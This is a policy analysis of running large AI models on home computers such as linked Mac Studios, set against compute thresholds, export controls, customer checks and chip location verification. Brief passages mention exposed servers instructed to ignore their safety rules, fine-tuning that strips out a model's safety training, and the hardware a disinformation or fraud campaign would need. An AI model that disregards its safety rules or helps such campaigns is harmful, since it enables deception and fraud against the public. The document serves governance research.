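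An attack can fail because it is too slow. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users, so an attacker had limited time. At the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, $46 per 100 million tokens, $1,000 buys about 2.2 billion tokens. If only 1 percent of those were output tokens, four Mac Studios running at the speed Apple measured for Muse Spark Open would need about a week just to generate them. Renting hardware would be faster, so the attacker's main reason to use a home machine would be to avoid leaving a record with the hosting company.

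### How much computing a harmful campaign needs

Many harmful uses need far less than this. In *Small models, big threats*, published in January, Puri (2026) of the research organisation RAND estimates the computing needed for disinformation, fraud and deepfakes. Many of the paper's references date from May 2025 or earlier, so its data are older than the publication date suggests.

Puri first downloaded test results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. For a given score and date, Puri took the models that had beaten the score and found their 25th-percentile size (a quarter of them were smaller). The size needed for an average score of 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard scored only 52 percent, so 35 percent was a middling result. Puri accepts that high benchmark scores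 do not guarantee that a model is useful.

Puri then simulated four campaigns, each based on real events.

| Campaign | Real example | Simulated work |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails | The 2015 fraud that cost the network company Ubiquiti over $46 million | 2,500–25,000 emails in 15–30 days |
| Disinformation | A network of 13,000 fake accounts that posted about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts in 15–30 days |
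| Voice cloning | Phone calls that imitate a relative in trouble | One spoken reply in 1–2 seconds |
| Deepfake nudes | DeepNude, an app from 2019 | 75,000–150,000 images in 50–100 days |

To find the cost of each email, image or spoken reply, Puri ran small text, image and speech models on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and measured their arithmetic and memory traffic. The required speed is

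required speed = total work ÷ duration of the campaign.

Puri repeated the calculation with many random combinations of model size, message length and duration. To allow for unforeseen factors that could raise or lower the computing requirements, Puri then widened the resulting ranges tenfold at each end. Even so, a large part of every range fell within the capacity of a single V100 or a single Apple M2 Ultra, the chip in an older Mac Studio. Export controls restricted neither chip. Ten V100s would cover even the highest estimates and would cost a few thousand dollars on eBay.

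A simple calculation confirms this for the disinformation campaign. In the most demanding case, a model with 30 billion parameters writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens in 15 days, or about 7.7 tokens per second. At 16 bits it reads 60 GB for each token, so it needs

7.7 × 60 ≈ 460 GB per second

of memory bandwidth. An M2 Ultra has 800. The arithmetic comes to about 0.5 trillion FLOP per second, less than 2 percent of what the newer M3 Ultra can do. Puri's tenfold allowance would raise the bandwidth to 4,600 GB per second, which explains why the highest estimates call for several chips.

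Puri compared bandwidth and arithmetic but not memory size. A 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 GB at 16 bits, which fits easily on an M2 Ultra but not on a V100, which has at most 32 GB. At 4 bits the model shrinks to about 17 GB and fits on a gaming card, so none of these campaigns requires a high-memory computer. Puri's results are therefore evidence of a blind spot that includes tens of millions of ordinary PCs.

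### Simulated campaigns and real ones

Puri simulated the computing and did not observe any attacks. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out such campaigns. The paper cites some supporting evidence. In one experiment, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group. In other experiments, people recognised deepfake faces and cloned voices only about 60 percent of the time, not much better than guessing.

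The evidence on fraudulent emails is less direct, because it comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model. Puri argues that several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it on LMArena. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 at 1,382 points and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1,367. But LMArena scores are based on users' votes for answers, and a model that scores well is not necessarily good at writing deceptive emails.

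Computing may not have been the main obstacle. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit accounts both predate modern language models. The people behind them needed convincing identities or thousands of accounts, and someone to do the writing. A home computer could save them labour, but it would not get them into a company's email system, and Puri's simulation starts with an attacker who already has access.

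DeepNude is the clearest real case in the paper. It used a lightweight image model that ran on easily available hardware, and people downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week. Copies kept circulating after the original site came down. Puri also cites large increases in email fraud and phishing after 2022. The reports behind those figures rarely identify the model criminals used, so they cannot show how much of the increase involved home computers, hosted chatbots or no AI at all.

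### Whether harmful uses stand out

Puri argues against lowering the amount of computing at which rules apply, because ordinary business and research need at least as much computing as the harmful campaigns. The paper also states that every ordinary workload it examined needs more computing than every harmful campaign, but its own figures contradict this.

| Workload | Computing, in trillion FLOP |
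|---|---|
| Transcribing one day's calls at a 20-person call centre | 10–100 |
| Checking one day's email for fraud at a 1,000-person company | 100–1,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Training a recommendation engine | 1–10 million |
| *Simulated disinformation campaign* | *10,000–600,000* |

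The last row, which is not in Puri's table, was calculated by multiplying two operations per parameter by the number of parameters and tokens in Puri's simulation. The campaign needs far more computing than the call centre or the email filter, and about as much as the driving or protein tasks. Only the recommendation engine clearly needs more.

Mistakes in the paper may explain some of this. It multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails and 100 tokens and gets 800,000 tokens instead of 10 million. With the correct number, the email filter needs about 10,000 trillion FLOP, the same as the smallest version of the campaign. The call-centre figure also looks too low, since it allows at most 170 million operations per second of speech.

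The amounts of computing needed for harmful and ordinary work overlap, so a threshold low enough to catch the disinformation campaign would also catch a laboratory studying proteins. Both would be using general-purpose computers, and counting operations would not distinguish them. The policy argument therefore does not depend on ordinary work always needing more computing than misuse.

### What internet scans find

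The best direct observations of home AI come from internet scans. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, researchers at the security company SentinelOne worked with Censys, which maps internet-connected devices. They looked for computers running Ollama, a popular free program for using open-weight models, that would answer requests from strangers. In 293 days they found 175,108 such computers in 130 countries. China had a little over 30 percent of them, according to The Hacker News (2026).

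Most of these computers were online only intermittently. The researchers saw 36 percent of them just once, while a core of about 23,000 produced 76 percent of all observations. Home internet providers often change their customers' IP addresses, so the scans may have counted some machines more than once.

It is unclear how many were in homes. By one classification, 56 percent were on fixed telephone or broadband networks, which also serve offices. By another, 32 percent were on residential and telecom networks and 32 percent belonged to the largest cloud providers. Between 56,000 and 98,000 addresses could therefore be homes. The researchers could not classify 16 to 19 percent of the total.

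These were mostly modest machines running fairly small models. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, followed by smaller ones, and 72 percent of the versions found used 4-bit precision. At that precision, a 14-billion-parameter model needs about 8 GB of memory, which an ordinary laptop has. But the scans took place before the M5 Ultra and Muse Spark Open appeared, so large models may be more common now.

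The scans revealed little about what people were doing. At least 201 computers, about 0.1 percent of the total, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. But the researchers could see only instructions that the software disclosed, and removing safety rules isn't proof of a crime. Almost half of the computers let their models use tools, such as running code or contacting other services.

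SentinelLABS is more worried about strangers misusing these computers. A spammer could use someone else's machine to write messages while the owner pays for the electricity. Requests relayed through a home connection could also appear to come from an ordinary household. SentinelLABS describes this as a risk and does not count actual cases. If it happens, a register of owners would lead investigators to the victim.

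### Why scans miss private machines

A scanner sends a request to each public internet address and records which ones answer. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so it does not answer a scanner unless the owner changes a setting to open it to the network. Most home routers also block incoming connections unless the owner allows them.

More frequent scanning would not solve this, because private machines never respond to scans. The researchers also searched only for Ollama, but the Mac clusters described earlier used Exo, MLX and other programs. Viticci's agents would not have appeared in the results, and neither would antirez's DeepSeek model unless he had deliberately opened it to the internet.

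The scans therefore find only people who were careless or wanted to share access. Someone planning a crime can stay out of the results by keeping the default setting. An internet provider might notice the download, since the 4-bit version of Muse Spark Open is almost 500 GB, and the download site may keep a record. Once downloaded, the model can run offline, and its owner can give it to someone else on a disk.

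### Sales and the memory shortage

*He admit it!* (Snell, 2026) reports that Apple sold more Macs in its 2026 financial year than in any previous year. *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a 23.7 percent rise in Mac revenue for the final quarter. Neither figure shows how many high-memory machines Apple sold, because both include basic Mac minis as well as $22,299 Mac Studios.

Delivery times are not much better evidence. Blake (2026), in *Apple Mac Mini and Mac Studio Face Supply Shortages*, reports waits of up to 12 weeks in the first half of the year and attributes them to demand from AI developers and businesses. That is plausible, but a memory shortage would cause the same delays without any change in demand. The article gives no sales numbers that would distinguish these causes.

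The shortage has restricted supply. Before the new Mac Studio came out, Apple had "gradually whittled down" the old model's memory options, according to 9to5Mac. Thurrott's *Apple's Mac Studio is Being Refreshed* adds that the base price had risen to $2,499. Buyers felt the shortage most at the top of the range, where nobody could order a new 512 GB machine between March and late October.

Miller reported that machines ordered on the first day would arrive in late November or early December, so almost all the 512 GB Mac Studios now in private hands must be the previous model, with the slower M3 Ultra chip. The new model's price is a further barrier, since going from the basic 96 GB to 512 GB adds $15,500.

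The shortage will probably keep limiting sales for a while. Tsai quotes reports that Apple expects memory prices to keep rising into 2027, and that its chief executive, John Ternus, called the current increases "unprecedented". The shortage slows the spread of large-memory computers without any action by regulators, but it does not affect machines that people already own, and it will end when memory makers build enough capacity.

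### Idle computing in ordinary homes

Ordinary computers are far more numerous. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues at Stanford estimate in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* that Americans own 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs that can run AI models reasonably well. They add about 40 million recent Macs, 20 to 25 million PCs with Nvidia RTX cards, and 10 to 15 million other PCs with AI circuits.

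They assume that each computer averages 150 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. They compare the total with 14 million data-centre chips at about 2,000 trillion each:

(70 million × 150) ÷ (14 million × 2,000) ≈ 0.38.

By their estimate, using these idle computers would add 30 to 40 percent to America's capacity for running AI models. The average of 150 trillion operations per second is probably too high for the Macs, which make up more than half of the machines. Even the M3 Ultra's graphics unit performs only 26 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and most Macs have much smaller chips, so most of the capacity would have to come from gaming PCs.

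The total is also not available for any single job, because slow connections prevent millions of homes from working together like a data centre and most of these computers lack the memory for a large model. The Stanford plan avoids both problems by having each device answer simple questions with a small model and send difficult ones to the cloud. The researchers cite a finding that models with fewer than 20 billion parameters correctly answered 88.7 percent of one-off chat and reasoning questions. That is a good result for everyday use, but it does not measure performance on long projects or hacking.

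High-memory machines are a tiny part of this stock. If one in a thousand of the 40 million Macs were a 512 GB Mac Studio with an M3 Ultra, a generous assumption, those 40,000 machines would together have the arithmetic speed of only about 1,050 H100s, or a small data centre. Linked in pairs, they could hold 20,000 separate copies of Muse Spark Open.

Dunnmon and colleagues want the US government to encourage local AI, partly because it keeps personal data away from central servers. They propose tax breaks for companies that move AI work onto customers' devices, and government purchasing rules that favour local AI. If the government adopted these policies, many more people would have a good reason to run models where no provider keeps a record.

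## What reporting, export and customer-check rules cover

None of the main AI rules in the United States or the European Union would require someone to report four linked 512 GB Mac Studios. The rules mostly set thresholds for training operations or chip speed, and these machines have a lot of memory but slow chips.

Four such machines make a good test case because that is the most testers have linked on a desk. Together they cost $89,196 and have 2,048 GB of memory, enough to hold the full 16-bit version of Muse Spark Open. The earlier estimate puts their combined speed at about 560 trillion FLOP per second, or 0.57 of an H100-equivalent.

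### Thresholds for training runs

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) sets out the main training thresholds. President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million.

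If the four Macs reach 30 percent of their peak speed, the EU threshold would take them

10²⁵ ÷ (0.3 × 5.6×10¹⁴) ≈ 6×10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 1,900 years. The Californian threshold would take 19,000 years, and even the old American threshold for biological models would take 19.

Fine-tuning Muse Spark Open on 100 million tokens would also fall far short of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, since it would take 400,000 times less computing. These laws place their duties on the company that trained the model, not on somebody who downloads it and runs it at home. If Meta trained Muse Spark Open on more than about 40 trillion tokens, the model would pass the threshold and Meta would have to carry out the evaluations.

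Executive Order 14110 also required owners to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second if its machines were in a single data centre and networked at over 100 gigabits per second. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft reporting rule raised the network threshold to 300. A Thunderbolt 5 cable exceeds the lower threshold at its advertised 120 gigabits per second, but not at the 50 to 60 that Geerling gives as its real speed.

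The four Macs are about 180,000 times too slow to reach the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, so the network test hardly matters here. Reaching that speed would take about 714,000 Mac Studios, costing roughly $16 billion. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so even this reporting duty no longer applies in the United States.

### A limit of sixteen H100s

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep a cluster of more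 than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The executive order's cluster threshold is about 6,300 times higher. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

Chips count as one cluster under this treaty if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job over any network. The four Macs meet all three conditions, but they have less than 4 percent of the computing speed that would require registration. Exceeding that limit would take 114 Mac Studios, which would cost $2.5 million. Somebody with 113 could run 56 copies of Muse Spark Open, one on each pair of machines, without registering any of the machines.

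Scher and colleagues count operations per second because their main concern is training. They mention high-bandwidth memory as another measure but consider it less important. On 16 H100s, a secret training run would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, even with efficient 8-bit arithmetic. They also wanted to avoid affecting hobbyists, who very rarely own $500,000 worth of AI chips.

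They also considered enforcement. They think an authority could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They therefore describe a limit of 16 as already challenging, but say it might have to fall to 8. Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, to prevent anyone from quietly building a large cluster from loose chips. A buyer would have to order eight Mac Studios at once to reach that level.

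The treaty's training limits come closer to what home machines can do. Four Mac Studios could reach 10²² FLOP, where a developer would need approval, in just under two years. For models that already exist, the treaty would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using parameters that are already public, but think governments could prevent large modifications.

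That is plausible for the largest modifications, since 10²³ FLOP would take the four Macs 19 years. Small modifications would remain legal without approval. With 10²² FLOP, the owner could tune Muse Spark Open on 40 billion tokens, 400 times the number in the 100-million-token example. Removing a model's safety training can take far less than that.

### Adding a limit on memory

Rahman, who works at the same institute, argues that counting speed alone leaves a gap. Simulations in the paper suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed existing and proposed training thresholds by spreading the work over many clusters, each too small to register, though this would cost more than using a single data centre. Chips with a lot of memory for their speed make this easier because each site can hold more of the model, or all of it.

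Rahman therefore proposes that a cluster should also count if it has more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the amount in 16 H100s. One sentence in the paper gives 4,000 GB instead, but this appears to be a mistake, because the comparison with 16 H100s and the paper's summary of countermeasures both use 1,280 GB.

The four Macs have no HBM, so their 2,048 GB would not count. Rahman deliberately leaves out cheaper kinds of memory, and gives the example of film-rendering farms whose graphics cards use GDDR, the usual memory on gaming cards. Concentrating on specialised chips is sensible for detecting secret training, but it misses machines that can be used for inference, because a large model also runs in slower memory.

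A later wording of Scher and colleagues' treaty adds the same 1,280 GB limit, but for "accelerator memory" without specifying HBM. The four Macs could well exceed this limit. The treaty's definition of AI chips includes graphics processors and any other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. The M5 Ultra's graphics processor has what Apple calls a Neural Accelerator in every core and can use nearly all of the machine's memory. A lawyer could still argue that memory shared with the main processor is not accelerator memory, so the drafters would need to specify whether it counts.

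The treaty's duties make sense for a company with hundreds of data-centre chips, but would be drastic for a film editor with three desktop computers. Within 120 days, the government would have to move the editor's cluster to a declared facility and list its location, serial numbers and connections in an international register. Any later transfer would need 14 days' notice and approval. Scher and colleagues suggest that owners of small clusters could use them remotely after the move. The treaty also forbids splitting up a cluster to avoid the rule, so the editor might not be able to keep the Macs at home by unplugging the cables between them.

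### What counting all memory would include

Suppose a government applied the 1,280 GB limit to every kind of memory and, like Scher and colleagues, treated all computers in one place as a cluster.

| Set of computers | Total memory | Above 1,280 GB? |
|---|---|---|
| Two 512 GB Mac Studios, as Meta suggests for Muse Spark Open | 1,024 GB | No |
| Four 256 GB Mac Studios, as in Apple's test | 1,024 GB | No |
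| The four Mac Studios that Apple lent to each outside tester | 1,536 GB | Yes |
| Four 512 GB Mac Studios | 2,048 GB | Yes |
| A gaming café with 41 RTX 5090 cards | 1,312 GB | Yes |
| An office with 81 laptops of 16 GB each | 1,296 GB | Yes |

This limit would miss both set-ups that Apple or Meta recommends for Muse Spark Open but cover an ordinary office. Lowering it to 500 GB would cover those set-ups, and even a single 512 GB Mac Studio, but it would also cover an office with 32 laptops.

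A narrower rule could count only computers that work together on one AI model. That would exclude the office and the café, but an authority would have to know what the machines were doing before it could tell whether they needed to register. Registration would also depend on a cable that the owner can unplug in seconds.

Memory bandwidth may be a better filter because manufacturers publish it. A rule that counted only memory with at least 700 GB per second of bandwidth would exclude office laptops and the DGX Spark but include the M3 Ultra, the M5 Ultra and the fastest gaming cards. If the threshold were 500 GB of such memory, the rule would cover one 512 GB Mac Studio or sixteen RTX 5090s. It would still mostly affect programmers, film editors and scientists, and would cover more of them with each new generation of chips.

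### Export controls and the data-centre test

Export controls apply when someone sends a chip to another country or to certain foreign-owned companies. They don't cover four Macs that an American buys and uses in Ohio, however fast the machines are. The controls are still relevant to home computing because they contain the most detailed legal definitions of an AI chip, and lawmakers have had to decide how to treat powerful chips that are not for data centres.

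In October 2023 the Commerce Department simplified the main entry for AI chips on its control list, known as 3A090, into two paragraphs, as Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records. The main measure is total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number, or TPP = F × b.

The score excludes speed gains from sparsity. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. An M5 Ultra scores about 140 × 16 = 2,240, or roughly 1,800 on the lowest estimate of its speed. The controls also use performance density, which is this score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This stops designers from avoiding the rules by selling several small, efficient chips instead of one large one.

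US export controls treat consumer chips differently from data-center chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, studied this difference before 2025 in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* Exports of the fastest gaming cards to China needed a licence in principle, but they qualified for an exception because the cards were not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". The government could refuse the exception in particular cases.

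IAPS found evidence that Chinese users were already running small and moderate AI workloads on American gaming cards. Workshops were refitting the cards with more memory or reshaping them for data centres. IAPS simulated three levels of investment and enforcement up to 2035, and estimated that a well-funded buyer could collect hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS expected that in 2025 data-centre chips would in practice train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards.

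The stockpile would have been enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly, but not to keep up with frontier models. IAPS estimated that it would equal at most about a fifth of the computing power of the AI chips China made itself. The study was mainly about training in large clusters, so its findings have little bearing on a person who wants to run one model at home.

IAPS recommended keeping the data-centre test for now, because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers could not work around. It hoped to see the test replaced eventually, and wanted the government to refuse exceptions for any future consumer chip highly suitable for large AI workloads. It expected companies to have good commercial reasons to keep consumer chips poor at AI, since this pushes businesses towards more expensive products, but warned that the trend could reverse.

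For memory, it has reversed. Apple promises "frontier-class" models "right on a user's desk", so the marketing that emphasises the machine's AI ability also places it outside the data centre and helps it qualify as a consumer product. The test depends on how Apple designed and marketed the computer, not on where a buyer puts it, so Mac Studios could still qualify if a company filled a warehouse with them.

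### Changes since 2025

In January 2025 the Commerce Department added a note to the stricter paragraph of 3A090 (Federal Register, 2025). The note requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. It was aimed at customers who lied to factories about what they were ordering, and it does not affect shop sales of finished desktops.

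A year later the government loosened its controls on data-centre chips. Tang and Tran (2026) explain in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that it began to consider applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American users. Some researchers estimated that this limit would still allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s. IAPS had expected demand for gaming cards to depend mainly on what else Chinese buyers could get, so legal H200s should make a stockpile of consumer machines less attractive.

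Congress may reverse that policy. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill requiring export licences for powerful chips, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In April, Republican and Democratic senators introduced their own version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which would cancel existing licences for China and temporarily block new ones.

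The bill's performance limits closely follow those of the existing controls, but it also sets limits on bandwidth. A chip is covered if it meets any one of these tests:

| Test in the bill | M5 Ultra | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Processing performance of 4,800 or more | About 1,800–2,240 | No |
| Performance of 2,400 or more and density of 1.6 or more | About 1,800–2,240 | No, but possibly by only 7 percent |
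| Performance of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 or more | Fast enough; density unknown | Only if the chip is smaller than about 560–700 mm² |
| Memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more | 1,200 GB/s | No |
| Interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more | 15 GB/s per Thunderbolt port | No |
| Memory and interconnect bandwidth of 1,700 GB/s or more combined | About 1,300 GB/s | No |

The bandwidth tests would cover chips like Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for China under earlier controls. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200, which would give it about 165 trillion FLOP per second, only slightly more than the M5 Ultra. But the H20 reads memory about three times as fast as the M5 Ultra, which makes it much better at serving many users.

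An M5 Ultra comes close to several of these limits. If it is 7 percent faster than the higher estimate, it would reach a performance of 2,400 and almost certainly meet the density test too. A successor with 17 percent more memory bandwidth would meet the bandwidth test. The RTX 5090 gaming card already meets it, at about 1,800 GB per second.

None of this would matter under the bill as written, because it excludes every chip and product "not designed or marketed for use in a data center", however fast. A Mac Studio would easily qualify for the exclusion. This is more generous than the system IAPS described, in which the fastest gaming cards needed an exception, although the bill would not repeal the existing controls.

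The bill has moved towards becoming law as part of the annual defence act. In June, Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee, offered the same definitions and exclusion in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). A July news report, reposted by Senator Banks's office as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), said the Senate's defence bill was expected to include it, along with the Chip Security Act, which concerns security functions for controlled chips. It described the Senate bill's prospects as still uncertain.

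### Customer checks in the cloud and in a shop

Cloud companies have a continuing relationship with everyone who rents their chips, so they are well placed to check customers' identities. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require such checks for advanced AI development. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares their scheme with the rules that require banks to look for money laundering. In later work with other colleagues, Heim suggested that cloud companies could also secure their computers, keep records, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules.

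In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reporting requirement, was revoked in January 2025.

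The draft did not lead to a working system. In February 2026, Tang and Tran wrote that cloud services still had no dedicated control regime, and cited reports that Chinese customers had used intermediaries to hide their identities. By then the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American chips over the internet. Enforcing it would require more customer checks.

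Besides recording a customer's name, a cloud company measures the customer's use for billing and can stop the work if it later discovers that the customer lied. A shop can do neither once it has sold a Mac Studio. The nearest equivalent to a cloud customer check would be an identity check at the till, but it would not show how the buyer later used the computer.

Even strict conditions on a sale are hard to enforce afterwards. Exporters of H200s must identify the final users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Tang and Tran expect this to be very hard to audit once the chips are in China, because owners can move them and shell companies can hide who controls them. A retailer selling to the public faces none of these conditions and has far more customers.

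Buyers can also divide their purchases. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted said that if a cloud customer can split a job among ten clusters, the authority may have to lower its threshold tenfold. The lower threshold would cover many more researchers and small companies, and may require providers to compare activity across accounts. The problem is worse in shops, because someone who wants four Macs can order one from each of four sellers. A check would have to apply to every machine to be sure of finding the cluster.

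The result for the four linked Macs depends on whether a rule counts their speed, their memory or their intended market.

| Rule or proposal | Status | What decides the case | Are the four Macs covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁰ operations per second; they perform 5.6×10¹⁴ | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP of training; about 1,900 years' work | No |
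| California SB 53 | Enacted in 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP of training; about 19,000 years' work | No |
| Scher and colleagues, speed limit | Proposal | 16 H100-equivalents; they have 0.57 | No |
| Scher and colleagues, later memory limit | Proposal | 1,280 GB of accelerator memory; they have 2,048 GB of unified memory | Probably |
| Rahman | Proposal | 1,280 GB of HBM; they have none | No |
| US export controls | In force | Export, chip performance and the data-centre test | No, if they stay in the country |
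| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bill | Export and the data-centre test | No |
| Cloud customer checks | Proposals | Renting from a provider; the owner bought them | No |

### Pools of volunteers

Scher and colleagues' treaty counts an internet pool as one cluster if its computers work together on a job, however far apart they are. The pool that trained Pluralis-8B had a nominal speed of about 40 H100s, so it would have exceeded the treaty's limit of 16. Every gaming PC in the pool would have been part of a forbidden cluster, even though almost none of the owners could have exceeded the limit alone.

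The treaty's training limits would also have applied, because Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B both fall within the range that requires approval. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve such a run in writing while "physically present at the training facility", and a volunteer run has no such facility. So in practice the treaty would prohibit open volunteer training at this scale, although an authority would still have to find the participants. The organisers would be easier to find, since both projects published their results.

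Customer checks might cover a commercial pool such as Darkbloom, which already needs some record of its customers and of the Mac owners it pays. That would depend on how a future cloud rule defined a provider, and a definition written with only data-centre owners in mind could easily leave Darkbloom out. A private group of friends who shared their machines without payment would have no provider for the rule to cover.

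### No duties for running a model

Ansari examined the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's voluntary code for frontier AI. All of them depend on the computing used to train a model, and none creates a duty based on the computing used to run it.

This leaves out a growing part of what makes models capable. A developer can let a model reason for longer, try a problem many times or use tools in a loop without training it further. In a hypothetical example from Ansari, a model might need 10²⁶ FLOP of training to do a task in one pass, while a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might manage it with enough repeated attempts. The second model would be below both the EU and the Californian thresholds.

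Home users can also make this trade if they are willing to wait. At the speed Apple measured for Muse Spark Open on four Macs, a 10,000-token attempt at a problem would take about four and a half minutes, and a hundred attempts would take seven and a half hours. The user would also need a way to pick the right answer, which is easy when the answer is a program that either runs or crashes, but much harder when it is a business plan.

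Ansari then looks at 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while they are running, and judges that the technology needed for 15 of them is in commercial use. These ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and a second person who independently rated seven of the mechanisms agreed exactly on five. The ratings also describe large commercial providers, and Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a limit on what the mechanisms can cover.

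That limit is serious for desktop machines because the ratings assume that an honest company runs the model for users who may be dishonest. When people run a downloaded model at home, the user is also the operator, so a dishonest user can't be separated from an honest operator. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model. Controls on a platform can survive fine-tuning, but a model can run on a private Mac Studio without one.

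## Engineering assessments of on-chip mechanisms

Any automatic check on a privately owned machine has to be built into the computer itself. Location checks are the most advanced kind, and Nvidia's version already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Usage meters, operating licences and on-chip limits on links are years away even for data centres. Macs and PCs have secure hardware that could support some of these functions, but it is much better at proving which machine somebody has than which AI model it is running.

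### Finding a chip by signal delay

A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its secure hardware and sends it back. The server then checks the signature and the time taken. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2, or d ≤ c × t ÷ 2.

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 1 millisecond must be within 150 km of it, since the signal travels both ways. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, which would reduce the distance to 100 km, but a cautious authority would use the speed of light in case the owner has a faster radio link. Servers in several places each give a circle, and the chip must be where they all overlap.

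The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. If a chip that should be in Singapore were in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, a server in Singapore would wait at least 25 milliseconds for the reply, compared with a millisecond or two from a local data centre. The owner could cheat by copying the secret key to a small computer in Singapore, so the scheme works only if the key cannot be extracted from the chip.

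*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough for the method and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has suitable secure hardware.

Nvidia has since built something similar. On 30 November it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. The software combines signal delays with data from the servers (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best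 (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

An error of 32 km corresponds to 0.2 milliseconds of unexplained delay, and a home broadband connection can easily add 10 milliseconds, or 1,500 km. If a Mac in Ohio took 15 milliseconds to answer a server in Chicago, the delay would show only that the Mac was within 2,250 km of Chicago, an area that includes Toronto, Montreal and Havana. More servers would narrow the area, but the home connection would inflate every distance estimate.

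Macs and PCs have a protected key and an internet connection, which are most of what a rough location check needs. Apple or Microsoft could probably add the rest in a software update. But location matters mainly for export controls, and confirming where a Mac is would not show how its owner used it.

### CSET's comparison of location checks

CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed these checks in their 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise discussed with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The checks address smuggling, which by one estimate brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

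The researchers compared physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and automatic geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

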